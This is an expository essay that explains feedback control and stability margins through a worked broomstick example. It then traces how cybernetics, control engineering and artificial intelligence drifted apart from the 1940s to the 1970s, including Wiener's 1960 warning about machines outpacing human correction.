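# Why control engineering and AI became separate fields, and what it cost AI safety

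## Feedback, stability and safety margins

Control engineering designs devices that keep a system behaving as wanted by measuring and correcting it. A thermostat does this for a room, and an autopilot for an aircraft. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that scientists and officials from 13 countries discussed in May 2026, defines alignment to cover intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. The two jobs look alike because in both, somebody compares what a system does with what people wanted and acts on the difference. In the 1940s, researchers largely studied feedback and thinking machines together, under the name of cybernetics, but by the 1970s the two had become separate fields.

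Here "control" means the engineering discipline. AI safety researchers also use the word for monitoring an AI system after its developers build it, and stepping in where needed.

### A loop small enough to work by hand

In control engineering, the plant is the system to be controlled, such as an aircraft or a furnace. The controller is the rule or device that turns measurements of the plant into corrective action. Together they form a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects its own later input. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, a textbook for scientists and engineers, warn that simple cause-and-effect reasoning becomes circular here, because the controller and the plant each affect the other. Engineers therefore have to analyse the loop as a whole, and the results are often counterintuitive.

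A broomstick standing upright on someone's palm tips faster the further it has already tipped. As a crude stand-in for it, take a plant whose error grows by 20% at every step unless something corrects it. Write x(t) for the error at step t. The controller measures the error and subtracts K times that amount:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − Kx(t) = (1.2 − K)x(t)

K is the gain, or how strongly the controller responds to a given error. Each step multiplies the error by the bracket. With K = 1 the bracket is 0.2, so each error is a fifth of the one before. With K = 2 it is −0.8, so the correction overshoots and the stick tips the other way, but each swing is smaller than the last. With K = 2.3 it is −1.1, and the swings grow by 10% a step. Errors die out when the bracket lies between −1 and 1, so K has to lie between 0.2 and 2.2. Within that range the loop is stable, meaning that disturbances die out or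 stay bounded instead of growing. Below 0.2 the correction is too weak to hold the stick, and above 2.2 it overshoots so far that it makes the error larger.

K = 1.2 looks clearly best, because it makes the bracket zero and removes the whole error in a single step, which no other gain can do. K = 0.6 removes only 40% of the error at each step and needs five steps to bring it below a tenth of its starting size. It also copes worse with a steady push. If a draught adds one unit of error at every step, the loop settles one unit away from upright with K = 1.2 and two and a half units away with K = 0.6. An engineer who trusted the equation completely would have no reason to choose the more cautious gain.

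But real systems differ from their equations. Suppose the hand moves further than the designer expected, making every correction too strong. With K = 1.2, the loop stays stable until the effective gain reaches 2.2, about 1.83 times its design value. With K = 0.6, the gain can rise by a factor of 3.67. These factors are examples of a stability margin, which is how much the gain or delay in a loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) describes such margins as safety factors for the mismatch between the plant model and the real system. Robustness is the broader term for keeping stability or performance when the real system differs from the model used in design.

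The loop with K = 0.6 also has a margin on the weak side, and it fails if the corrections lose more than two thirds of their strength. A plant that is unstable on its own needs constant control, so switching the controller off or turning it down too far is not a safe fallback.

### A measurement one step old

So far K = 1.2 has given up little. It is the fastest gain available, and it would take an error of more than 80% in the strength of the correction to upset it. Now let the controller work from a measurement that is one step old, as a person does who needs a moment to see the stick move:

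x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − Kx(t−1)

The table follows an error of 100 that appears at step 0 in a loop that was at rest until then.

| Step | K = 1.2, fresh measurement | K = 1.2, one step old | K = 0.6, fresh measurement | K = 0.6, one step old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| 2 | 0 | 24 | 36 | 84 |
| 3 | 0 | −115 | 22 | 29 |
| 4 | 0 | −167 | 13 | −16 |
| 5 | 0 | −62 | 8 | −36 |
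| 6 | 0 | 126 | 5 | −34 |
| 7 | 0 | 226 | 3 | −19 |
| 8 | 0 | 120 | 2 | −2 |
| 9 | 0 | −127 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | −296 | 1 | 12 |

The gain that was perfect now makes the stick swing back and forth, farther each time. At step 2 the error is almost zero, but the controller is still responding to the previous step's error of 120, so it moves the stick to −115.

To find the exact limits, assume the error is multiplied by some number z at each step. Then z² = 1.2z − K, and the product of the two roots is K. When K is above 0.36, the roots are a complex pair, so the error oscillates, and each root has size √K. The oscillations therefore shrink if K is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The lower limit stays at 0.2, so the stable range has shrunk from 0.2–2.2 to 0.2–1. At K = 1.2 the oscillations grow by a factor of √1.2 a step, or about 9.5%. At K = 0.6 the loop still settles, with the oscillations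 shrinking by about 23% a step.

So the best design for the model can fail on a slightly different system. In the toy loop, the plant and controller stayed the same and only the age of the measurement changed. Pablo Parrilo, a control theorist at MIT, told a machine learning class in *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals* (2019) that optimality does not guarantee robustness and may hurt it. The toy loop supports him only in part, because a whole step of delay is a large change for a controller that acts at every step. Researchers in optimal control, which chooses the best controller for a stated objective and model, became uncomfortable about how small a change could make a serious design fail.

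Delay also reduces the stability margin of loops that remain stable. The gain of 0.6 can rise by a factor of 3.67 before the loop becomes unstable if measurements are fresh, but only by a factor of 1.67 if they are one step old. An engineer who checked one fault at a time would miss this, because the loop with K = 0.6 stays stable if its gain doubles or if its measurements arrive a step late. If both happen, it diverges, as the table's third column shows.

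The faster an uncorrected error grows, the less delay a feedback loop can tolerate. Suppose the error is multiplied by a at each step instead of by 1.2. With a one-step delay, the loop is then stable only if the gain K is between a − 1 and 1. At a = 2, when the error doubles at every step, no value of K makes the loop stable, although a controller that remembers its own past corrections can do better. Balancing a broomstick shows the same effect. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers that was published years later, Stein (2003) points out that a short stick falls faster than a long one, while the person's reactions stay the same. He estimates that people can correct errors at up to about two cycles a second, and his curves show the difficulty rising steeply for sticks shorter than a foot and a half.

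The loop also shows why nobody can judge a component apart from its surroundings. A bench test of the controller would feed it an error of 100 and look for a correction of 120. A controller with K = 1.2 passes that test even though it is perfect in one loop and ruinous in another. Åström and Murray give the example of a microphone in a room with the amplifier turned up too high. The microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker can all be in perfect order while the loop they form howls. A loop can also work when one of its components is unstable on its own. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was unstable and would crash if the pilot let go of the stick, but with the pilot in control it could fly, and the instability made it manoeuvrable.

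### Gain margin and phase margin

Engineers usually report robustness as a pair of numbers. One is the gain margin, the factor by which the loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. They often express it in decibels, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor, so a doubling is about 6 decibels. The toy loop with fresh measurements has an upward gain margin of 5.3 decibels at K = 1.2 and 11.3 decibels at K = 0.6.

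The phase margin concerns timing. A disturbance in the form of a steady wave travels around the loop and comes back late, and larger or smaller than it started. Engineers measure the lateness in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. Fast waves usually return weaker and slow ones stronger, and at a frequency in between, called the crossover frequency, the wave returns at its original size. If the wave at that frequency is so late that the correction pushes the same way as the error, the oscillation keeps itself going. The phase margin is how many more degrees of lateness the loop can take before that happens.

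Dividing the phase margin by the crossover frequency converts it from degrees to time. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, calls the result the delay margin and recommends at least one sampling period for a robust design, with three quarters of a period as the minimum. For K = 1.2, the phase margin is 49 degrees and the crossover wave completes a cycle in about 5.5 steps, so the delay margin is three quarters of a step. A full step of delay therefore makes the loop unstable, as the table showed. For K = 0.6, the phase margin is only slightly larger, at 56 degrees, but the wave takes 12 steps to complete a cycle, so the delay margin is nearly two steps. The higher gain reduces the delay margin mainly by making the loop faster.

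Engineers decide how much margin is enough by convention and experience. Åström and Murray call a gain margin of 2 to 5 and a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees reasonable. Seiler and colleagues give 6 decibels and 45 degrees as typical requirements, and NASA aims for 6 decibels and 30 degrees in its launch vehicles. The gain margin at K = 1.2 falls just short of 6 decibels, so an engineer following that rule would have rejected it even without considering a late measurement. K = 0.6 passes all of these tests.

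Some plants cannot be controlled with the usual margin. The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, and at some speeds any uncorrected deviation of its nose from level flight would double in roughly an eighth of a second. Because the frame bent and the computers sampled slowly, the controller could not act reliably on anything much faster than six cycles a second. Stein used these two facts and a conservation law of feedback to calculate that the design could reach a phase margin of about 35 degrees, short of the 45 that the military specification required. Several teams searched for an acceptable controller and none found one, so the aircraft flew under special relief from the specification. According to Stein, whose employer Honeywell supplied the control hardware, the teams' early use of automated design tools kept them from seeing the limit until late in the project.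 Although the margin did not make the X-29 safe, everyone involved could use it to see how little protection the aircraft had and to compare it with other aircraft.

Gain margin allows only for an error in strength, and phase margin only for an error in timing, but real plants have both errors at once, as the toy loop does when its gain doubles and its measurements age. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop that has a phase margin of 45 degrees and stays stable if its gain doubles or falls to a fifth, yet a small combination of the two errors can destabilise it. They add that simple controllers designed by hand seldom had this problem. A computer searching a rich class of controllers can easily produce it, raising both margins while the real robustness falls. A fixed margin requirement also doesn't suit every plant. Their measurements from many hard disk drives agree with the design model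 for slow movements but scatter away from it for fast ones, so a loop that has to act quickly needs more than the customary 45 degrees.

### The question for AI safety

All this requires an equation for the plant, or at least a stated range of equations, which is the obvious difficulty in applying it to AI. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025), a position paper in favour of applying control theory to AI, surveys the main families of alignment methods and finds the direct application of control theory "often implicit or absent". This is Perrier's reading of the literature, and he gives no count. He also acknowledges the main criticism of his proposal, that methods which need a known model are infeasible for systems this complicated. If the critics are right, AI safety may have lost nothing by not applying control theory directly.

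Engineers still need the assurance that margins provide when they have no equation for the system. Parrilo asked his class how anyone will be convinced that a deployed machine learning system works, and whether the answer would be theorems or extensive simulation. He noted that a 99.9% success rate would mean 90 crashes a day among the 90,000 daily flights in the United States. By then, control engineers had spent decades working on why a design that works on its model can fail when the gain is off, the measurement is late or the surroundings disturb the system. Did AI safety lose these ideas when the fields separated, and if so, does it matter?

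## 1943 to 1960: Cybernetics and the naming of artificial intelligence

In the early 1940s, control engineering and AI were not yet separate fields. During the Second World War, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. If a shell takes 20 seconds to reach a bomber flying at 100 metres a second, the gunner has to aim two kilometres ahead of it, so the device had to predict where the aircraft would be. According to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, it extended the aircraft's recent path forward, within the known limits on how sharply an aeroplane can manoeuvre. The predictor never worked very well, but Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth concluded that the gun had to keep correcting itself as both it and the aircraft moved.

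The three men thought the idea behind it applied much more widely. In 1943 they published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", teleology being the explanation of behaviour by its goal. Their central idea was negative feedback, which brings a mechanism closer to a goal, as in a thermostat. Engineers could build machines that had purpose in this sense, though behaviourist psychologists of the time dismissed talk of purpose as too metaphysical for science. According to Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Wiener thought a person's intentional movement was essentially the same as the motion of a torpedo following its target.

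The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published the other founding paper the same year. They treated a neuron as a switch that fires when enough of its inputs fire. A neuron that fires only when both of its two inputs fire computes "and", one that fires when either does computes "or", and an input that blocks firing supplies "not". Networks of such switches can express any formula of elementary logic. *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world* quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who took the paper to show that a suitable finite network could carry out "anything that can be exhaustively and unambiguously described".

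Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's thinking machine gets things right by acting, seeing how far off it was and correcting, while McCulloch and Pitts's does so because somebody has arranged the correct logic inside it. In 1943 nobody had to choose between the two approaches, and the same people pursued both. In January 1945 all five authors formed a small Teleological Society, which von Neumann joined along with Herman Goldstine and Howard Aiken, two builders of early computers.

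A larger group, chaired by McCulloch, met in New York on 8 and 9 March 1946 for the first of ten meetings funded by the Josiah Macy Foundation. The American Society for Cybernetics lists a core group of 21, including Wiener, von Neumann, Pitts and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. They discussed feedback in living things and societies, a subject that had no short name until Wiener coined "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman, in the summer of 1947. His book Cybernetics: Or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine came out in 1948. The Ratio Club, which began meeting in Britain in 1949, was more interested than the American group in building things. Its members included the mathematician Alan Turing and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby.

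### A machine that rewired itself

Ashby had arrived at feedback on his own, in a 1940 paper. He started from homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's account of how a body keeps its temperature, blood pressure and blood sugar within limits. Ashby wanted a mechanism that could do this without anyone specifying how. It would have a few "essential variables" that must stay within a range, and it would keep its settings as long as they did. When one strayed, the mechanism would change its settings at random until the essential variables were back in range.

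In 1947, by Asaro's account, Ashby built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It was an analog computer, representing quantities by continuously varying electrical currents instead of digits. Its four interconnected units searched for a pattern of currents that would hold steady against outside disturbances. The machine therefore had two kinds of feedback. The first pushed a straying variable back towards its place, and the second replaced the first when the first stopped working.

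The broomstick loop, in which each step multiplies the error by 1.2 − K, illustrates the procedure. Suppose the gain K is 0.6, so the error shrinks at each step, until somebody crosses two wires and each correction pushes the wrong way. The gain is now −0.6 and the multiplier is 1.8, so an error of 1 grows to 1.8, 3.2, 5.8 and then 10.5. If the permitted range is 10 either side of upright, the error is now out of range, and the machine draws a new gain at random from between −1 and 3. Suppose it draws 2.8. The multiplier becomes −1.6 and the error swings to −16.8, which is still out of range, so the machine draws again and gets 0.9. The multiplier is now 0.3, and the error shrinks to −5.0, then −1.5, then −0.5. The error is back in range, so the machine keeps this gain. It has recovered without anyone diagnosing the fault and without using an equation for the stick.

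Half of the gains between −1 and 3 give a stable loop, so a search like this tends to be short, but it can take much longer with more parts. If four separate loops all had to be stable at once, each with an even chance, the search would take 16 draws on average. With twenty loops it would take about a million. The rule also ignores stability margins. Had the first draw been 2.15, the error would have gone from 10.5 to just under 10 and the machine would have stopped searching, although raising the gain by another 3% would make that loop unstable. The search also drove the error to 16.8, well outside the permitted range, before it found a gain that worked. Currents on a laboratory bench can reach such values without harm, but a comparable error could destroy an aircraft in flight.

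According to Asaro, the Homeostat provided a model of goal-directed search that later became central to AI. If so, AI researchers adopted the search without the essential variables, because most of the programs that followed had nothing like a body temperature to keep within limits.

### The summer at Dartmouth

The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in a proposal dated 31 August 1955. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, wrote it with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had founded information theory. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support ten people for two months of work on abstraction, creativity, networks of neurons, self-improving machines and computers that use language. They started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so precisely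 that a machine could simulate it.

The Dartmouth conjecture is similar to von Neumann's remark about McCulloch and Pitts. In both, a precise description leads to a working machine. Von Neumann left open how much of thinking anybody could describe exactly, while the Dartmouth organisers conjectured that people could describe all of it. Feedback hardly comes into the conjecture, although the list of topics still included neuron networks, which came straight out of cybernetics.

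The meeting, held in the summer of 1956, was underfunded and sparsely attended. McCarthy recalls in his memoir *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the foundation gave $7,500 of the $15,000 he had asked for, and gave it so late that most people already had summer plans. Some of those he invited never came, most of the rest came for short visits that only partly overlapped, and there was "no real joint work". McCarthy writes that he and Minsky "had theories", but only two groups had results from working programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw reported on their Logic Theory Machine, which proved theorems, and Arthur Samuel of IBM reported on a program that learned to play checkers (draughts).

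Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants, kept a list of who attended the Dartmouth workshop. Its 20 entries include Ashby, McCulloch, and Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener on the gun predictor and gave a talk at Dartmouth in August. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which traces the history of AI as a social construction, describes "many" of the Dartmouth attendees as veterans of the Macy conferences. That seems overstated. Of the 21 people in the first Macy core group, only Bigelow and McCulloch are on Solomonoff's list, though Ashby and Shannon, who are also on it, had been guests at later Macy meetings. Even so, four out of 20 is a surprising overlap for a field that was supposed to be making a clean break from cybernetics.

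Neither Wiener nor von Neumann, who was dying of cancer, is on the list. Donald MacKay, a British physicist from the Ratio Club, had agreed to come for the whole period but did not.

### Why McCarthy wanted a new name

McCarthy explained his choice of name at least twice, both times about thirty years later. His account in the 1987 memoir doesn't mention cybernetics. He recalls that he and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume, and that Shannon, who didn't want to seem arrogant, ruled out any title that hinted at machine intelligence. They called it *Automata Studies* instead. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and when the summer project needed a name he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast".

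The better-known explanation comes from McCarthy's review (1988) of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by sociologists and philosophers. He writes there that one of his reasons for inventing the term was to "escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought the field's concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Since he calls this only one of his reasons, both explanations can be true. It would matter a good deal to know whether the intellectual objection or the personal one weighed more with him in 1955.

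In the same review, McCarthy scolds one contributor for not obtaining the Dartmouth proposal or asking the Rockefeller Foundation for its memoranda. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell, later did this kind of archival work. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011) draws on unpublished records and treats the relations between the three subjects in its title as complex, which fits badly with a story of simple escape.

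Records from the time support McCarthy's account of avoiding Wiener better than his account of avoiding cybernetics. On 26 May 1956 he sent Robert Morison, who handled the grant at the foundation, a list of 11 people he expected at the meeting. Bigelow and MacKay were among the six due to stay for the whole period. Bigelow was a co-author of Wiener's feedback paper, so McCarthy is unlikely to have invited him for the summer if he wanted to get away from cybernetics itself. After the meeting McCarthy listed 47 people interested in "the artificial intelligence problem", to whom he meant to send documents. The list includes Ashby, Bigelow, MacKay and McCulloch. Ten of the people on it have MIT addresses, but Wiener, who taught there, is not on it. This doesn't prove that McCarthy left him out on purpose, but it is what one would expect if he was avoiding Wiener more than cybernetics.

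In the review, McCarthy also says that the 1956 Dartmouth meeting gave the first public emphasis to the idea that programming computers, rather than building special machines, was the key to AI. He adds that none of Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay thought in those terms. This claim gets less attention than the remark about gurus but probably mattered more. In the letter to Morison, which again supports him, the stated plan was for the group to concentrate on "devising a way of programming a calculator to form concepts".

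McCarthy qualifies the claim himself. Turing had made the same point in 1950, although a panel of AI pioneers told McCarthy in about 1979 that they had not read Turing's paper early on. Newell and Simon, Samuel, and Alex Bernstein of IBM had written programs before the meeting. By his 1987 account, McCarthy didn't think much about using computers until 1955, and Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis was about AI but not about computers. The organisers had therefore adopted the idea only recently, which may help explain why they wanted to draw the line so sharply.

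If programming was the key, then the Homeostat was a dead end as a way of working, because Ashby had to build or rewire something to make it do anything else, while a programmer could type new instructions. This is a good argument against analog machines but not against feedback, which runs just as well on a digital computer, as the broomstick loop does with its numbered steps. Samuel's checkers program, one of the two working programs at Dartmouth, used feedback to learn, because the results of its games changed how it played the next ones. The other program proved theorems, which don't change while a program works on them, so it didn't have to handle late measurements or disturbances like a gust of wind. Someone who took theorem-proving as the model of intelligence would have had little reason to study stability, and McCarthy's own interest was in logic.

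Mitchell judges in *Symbols versus Cybernetics* that the meeting brought no dramatic advance but did distinguish the new field from neighbouring ones and settle what it would work on. The name "artificial intelligence" took time to catch on, and Newell and Simon kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years.

Some later writers think Wiener's approach eventually prevailed. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, repeats a judgement that Wiener's agenda, with its ties to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, now dominates under McCarthy's label. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) likewise describes the past decade's progress as closer to the cybernetics of the 1940s than to the Dartmouth programme. This seems right for neural networks trained on data, but it is less clear that the concern with stability returned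 along with the statistical methods.

### Wiener's warning

By the end of the 1950s, the public was worried about automation. According to Hong, American manufacturing had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Wiener lectured on automation in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, he argued against the comforting belief that machines can produce nothing that people have not put into them.

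Wiener's main evidence was the checkers machines at IBM, where Samuel worked. Such a machine scores each possible move with a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stops playing and works out from the record of past games which weights would have correlated best with winning. Wiener reported that it could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours. He concluded that machines of this kind "most definitely escape" from the completely effective control of their makers.

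Writers on AI have often quoted one sentence from the article, usually the end of it, where Wiener tells people to make certain that the purpose they give a machine is the one they truly want and "not merely a colorful imitation" of it. He gives this advice only for a machine that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started it, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the information to step in before it finishes. The purpose therefore has to be right from the start.

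The pages before the warning show that Wiener meant the condition seriously. "Human action is a feedback action", he writes, so an off switch is not enough. People also need information about when to use it. He compares people without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because the brain receives no signal about where the legs are. Information can also arrive in time and still be useless if nobody understands it yet. Wiener allows that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only years after it has finished its job. In the section after the warning, he names the mismatch in speed between people and machines as one of the chief causes of danger, and adds that similar trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

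A machine is too fast if it does serious damage before its owner notices, even if that takes months. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 more bottles a day than it can sell. An owner who counts the stock every week finds 7,000 unsold bottles and slows the machines. One who finds out after six months has about 180,000. The purpose was equally wrong in both cases, but the longer delay turned a small loss into bankruptcy. An owner who had programmed the factory to match its sales could have counted the stock far less often. Up to a point, then, a good purpose and quick feedback can substitute for each other, as long as somebody can undo the damage.

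Wiener's article also warns about mistaken goals in cases where delay is not a problem. Just before the famous sentence, he says that when two very different agencies work together and communicate their purpose incompletely, the results will be unsatisfactory. He had held that view for at least a decade. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a draft he wrote for *The New York Times* in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what people asked for instead of what they ought to have asked for. In the 1960 article he also imagines a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games, and if the scoring did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while losing everything else. The action in this example is also irrevocable. On Wiener's account,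 a mistaken goal gives a bad result in any case, and the result becomes a disaster when people are too late to correct it.

He gave no figure for how late is too late. Engineers could calculate one for simple loops, using a theory that Asaro traces from Harry Nyquist's 1932 work to a general treatment of self-correcting machinery in 1945. But the calculation needs an equation for every part of the loop, and nobody had the equations for a loop that included a learning machine and an owner who did not understand it.

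### Samuel's reply

Samuel, who knew more than anyone about the machine in dispute, replied in *Science* that September that Wiener was wrong. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces in shortened form. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and, apart from occasional malfunctions, outputs nothing that has not been put into it. In his view, its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer set.

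This was the belief Wiener had started by rejecting, so to some extent the two men were simply contradicting each other. Samuel was surely right that the computers of 1960 had no will. But the bottle factory has no will either, and it bankrupts its owner by doing exactly what he programmed it to do. The subsidiary intentions do follow from the programmer's rules, but that doesn't help much if the machine can act on them before the programmer has worked them out. Samuel could trace every weight in his checkers program back to instructions he had written, and he still lost to it.

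Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) looked back on an earlier essay of Wiener's and called Wiener's later fears "almost paranoid" and largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that machines were dangerous not because they had a will of their own, but only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is very close to Samuel's own position in 1960. Samuel attributed Wiener's earlier calm partly to a belief that computers would always remain far simpler than brains. By 1960, Wiener was writing about Samuel's checkers program, which could beat Samuel himself.

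## 1957 to 1980: Separate funders, societies and mathematics

Into the early 1960s, people from control engineering, brain research and programming who wanted to build thinking machines went to the same conferences. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, remembers this as "one big, somewhat chaotic, scientific happening". Newell, who had brought the Logic Theory Machine to Dartmouth, warns readers that he is a partisan in this history.

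The people at these conferences disagreed about whether to describe intelligence with continuous quantities such as voltages or with programs, and whether machines should first recognise patterns or solve problems. They also disagreed about whether to look to neurophysiology or psychology for ideas, and whether a machine should learn its task or need only perform a hard task well. Newell recalls researchers holding a wide range of combinations of these views. By about 1965 the views had lined up into two groups. Researchers who used continuous quantities, mostly to work on recognition and learning, ended up in electrical engineering departments. Those who wrote problem-solving programs ended up in computer science departments and kept the name AI.

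Researchers can disagree about all of this without forming separate professions. Money, professional societies, mathematics, and the customers waiting for results might explain why these researchers did.

### A new source of money

AI began on a small scale. When McCarthy and Minsky set up their project at MIT in 1957, the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory gave them, in McCarthy's words, "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". In return, they supervised some of the laboratory's mathematics students. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, dates AI's expansion to 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for information processing. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to work closely together, arrived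 that October to run it.

By 1965 the office had a budget of $15 million, far more than older agencies such as the Office of Naval Research could offer. It didn't send proposals to outside reviewers. According to the National Research Council, a programme manager with a good idea had to convince only the head of the office and the head of ARPA. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) cites an estimate by James Fleck that MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what ARPA and the Air Force spent on AI research between 1964 and 1974. At MIT, AI took roughly a third of the $2.3 million a year that went to Project MAC, a programme mainly about letting many people share one computer. That share is about $770,000 a year, although the council elsewhere gives the AI laboratory's money from the project as $1 million, without stating a period.

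McCarthy later wrote that without this arrangement AI would have grown much more slowly in the United States, because its founders would have had to win over physicists, psychologists or electrical engineers on the committees that advised the National Science Foundation. The electrical engineers would have included the people most likely to ask about feedback and stability, so AI researchers also missed some useful questions.

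Control engineers had no funder like Licklider, and much of their money was tied to a specific vehicle or factory. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the early work on adaptive control, in which the controller changes its own parameters while it operates, to autopilots for high-performance aircraft. These aircraft flew in such a wide range of conditions that a controller with fixed gains would have restricted them to a small part of that range.

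Funding does not easily explain the split, because the two fields had begun to separate before 1962, when they still shared a funder. The Air Force, through its think tank RAND, paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theory Machine in the same years that it wanted better autopilots. ARPA's new office also supported more than logic and search. The National Research Council includes pattern recognition and "intelligent automata" among the subjects Licklider and his immediate successors funded.

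Money better explains why the quarrel became so bitter. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, designed the Perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that learned to classify images, and the Navy funded it generously. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about what simple versions of it could not do. The best-known example concerns a single neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its two inputs exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold makes this neuron fire when exactly one input is on and not otherwise. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold, and the threshold can't be negative because the neuron must not fire when both inputs are off. The two weights together would then also exceed the threshold, so the neuron would fire when both inputs are on. A second layer of neurons solves this problem, but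 there was no widely known way to train one at the time.

In an interview quoted in the Open University's *Conclusion* to a course on AI and cybernetics, Papert later admitted that there was some hostility behind the book. He thought research on such networks was wasting funds and energy, and added, "Money was at stake." Rosenblatt died in 1971, and funding for neural networks then stopped, according to Cardon and colleagues. AI thereby lost the branch whose mathematics would have been most familiar to control engineers.

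### Societies came late, departments did not

Control engineers organised before AI researchers did. In October 1954, thirteen people met at MIT and elected the first officers of a Professional Group on Automatic Control within the Institute of Radio Engineers (IRE). McCarthy and his colleagues dated their proposal for Dartmouth ten months later, so the control engineers cannot have organised to get away from AI. They also had other places to meet. At the rival American Institute of Electrical Engineers, eleven committees took an interest in control at some point between 1947 and 1957, and the mechanical engineers had a division for instruments and regulators. Control Engineering's *Let's pull together—again* (1955) recalls that the editors of a trade magazine had argued that the existing organisations had plenty of room for everybody.

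| | Control engineering | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professional group | 1954, the IRE group | 1966, SIGART, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery |
| Specialist journal | 1956, the IRE group's *Transactions on Automatic Control* | 1970, *Artificial Intelligence* |
| International congress | 1960, held by the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), which dates from 1957 | 1969, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) |

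*50th anniversary of the IEEE Control Systems Society* (Birdwell, 2004) gives the dates for the IRE group and its journal. The two American electrical institutes merged in 1963, and the group became part of the new IEEE. American AI researchers got their own national society, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, only in 1979.

These dates are evidence against the societies having caused the split. Newell judged that the two camps had separated by 1965, before American AI researchers had a group, a journal or a regular conference of their own. At the second IJCAI, held in London in 1971, the organisers decided to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition. Newell thought the decision reflected a separation that had already happened.

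University departments are a more likely cause of the split. Stanford and Carnegie both established computer science departments in 1965, and *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, describes AI as one of the most prestigious parts of the new discipline. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon were four of the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The new departments dealt almost entirely with software and left hardware to the electrical engineers. A student could therefore finish a doctorate in AI without studying stability margins, or one in control without writing a search program.

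The history of cybernetics supports the same conclusion. *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) recounts how a Washington luncheon club founded the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, amid fears that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in the subject. The society soon had a journal, with help from a National Science Foundation grant. But the few university programmes in cybernetics usually closed when their founders retired or died. The leading laboratory, at the University of Illinois, also lost its government funding in the early 1970s, after Congress restricted military funds to research with a military purpose. Cybernetics dwindled despite its society and journal, apparently because it lacked departments that could keep producing students.

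### Fixed variables and changing symbols

In the introduction to their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ask why AI and control theory are separate fields. They note that one branch of modern control theory concerns the design of systems that maximise an objective over time, which is roughly their own definition of AI. Their answer is that each group kept to the problems its mathematics suited. Control engineers used calculus and matrix algebra, which suit systems described by a fixed set of continuous variables. The founders of AI wanted to escape that limit. Logic and computation let them work on language, vision and planning, which Russell and Norvig say "fell completely outside the control theorist's purview".

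The broomstick loop shows what control engineers gained from their mathematics. Its state, the error, is a single number, and so is its gain, K. A stability margin makes sense only because K can change by small amounts. An engineer can raise K by 10% and check whether the error still shrinks. Small changes in K usually have small effects, so checking a few values reveals a lot about the values in between.

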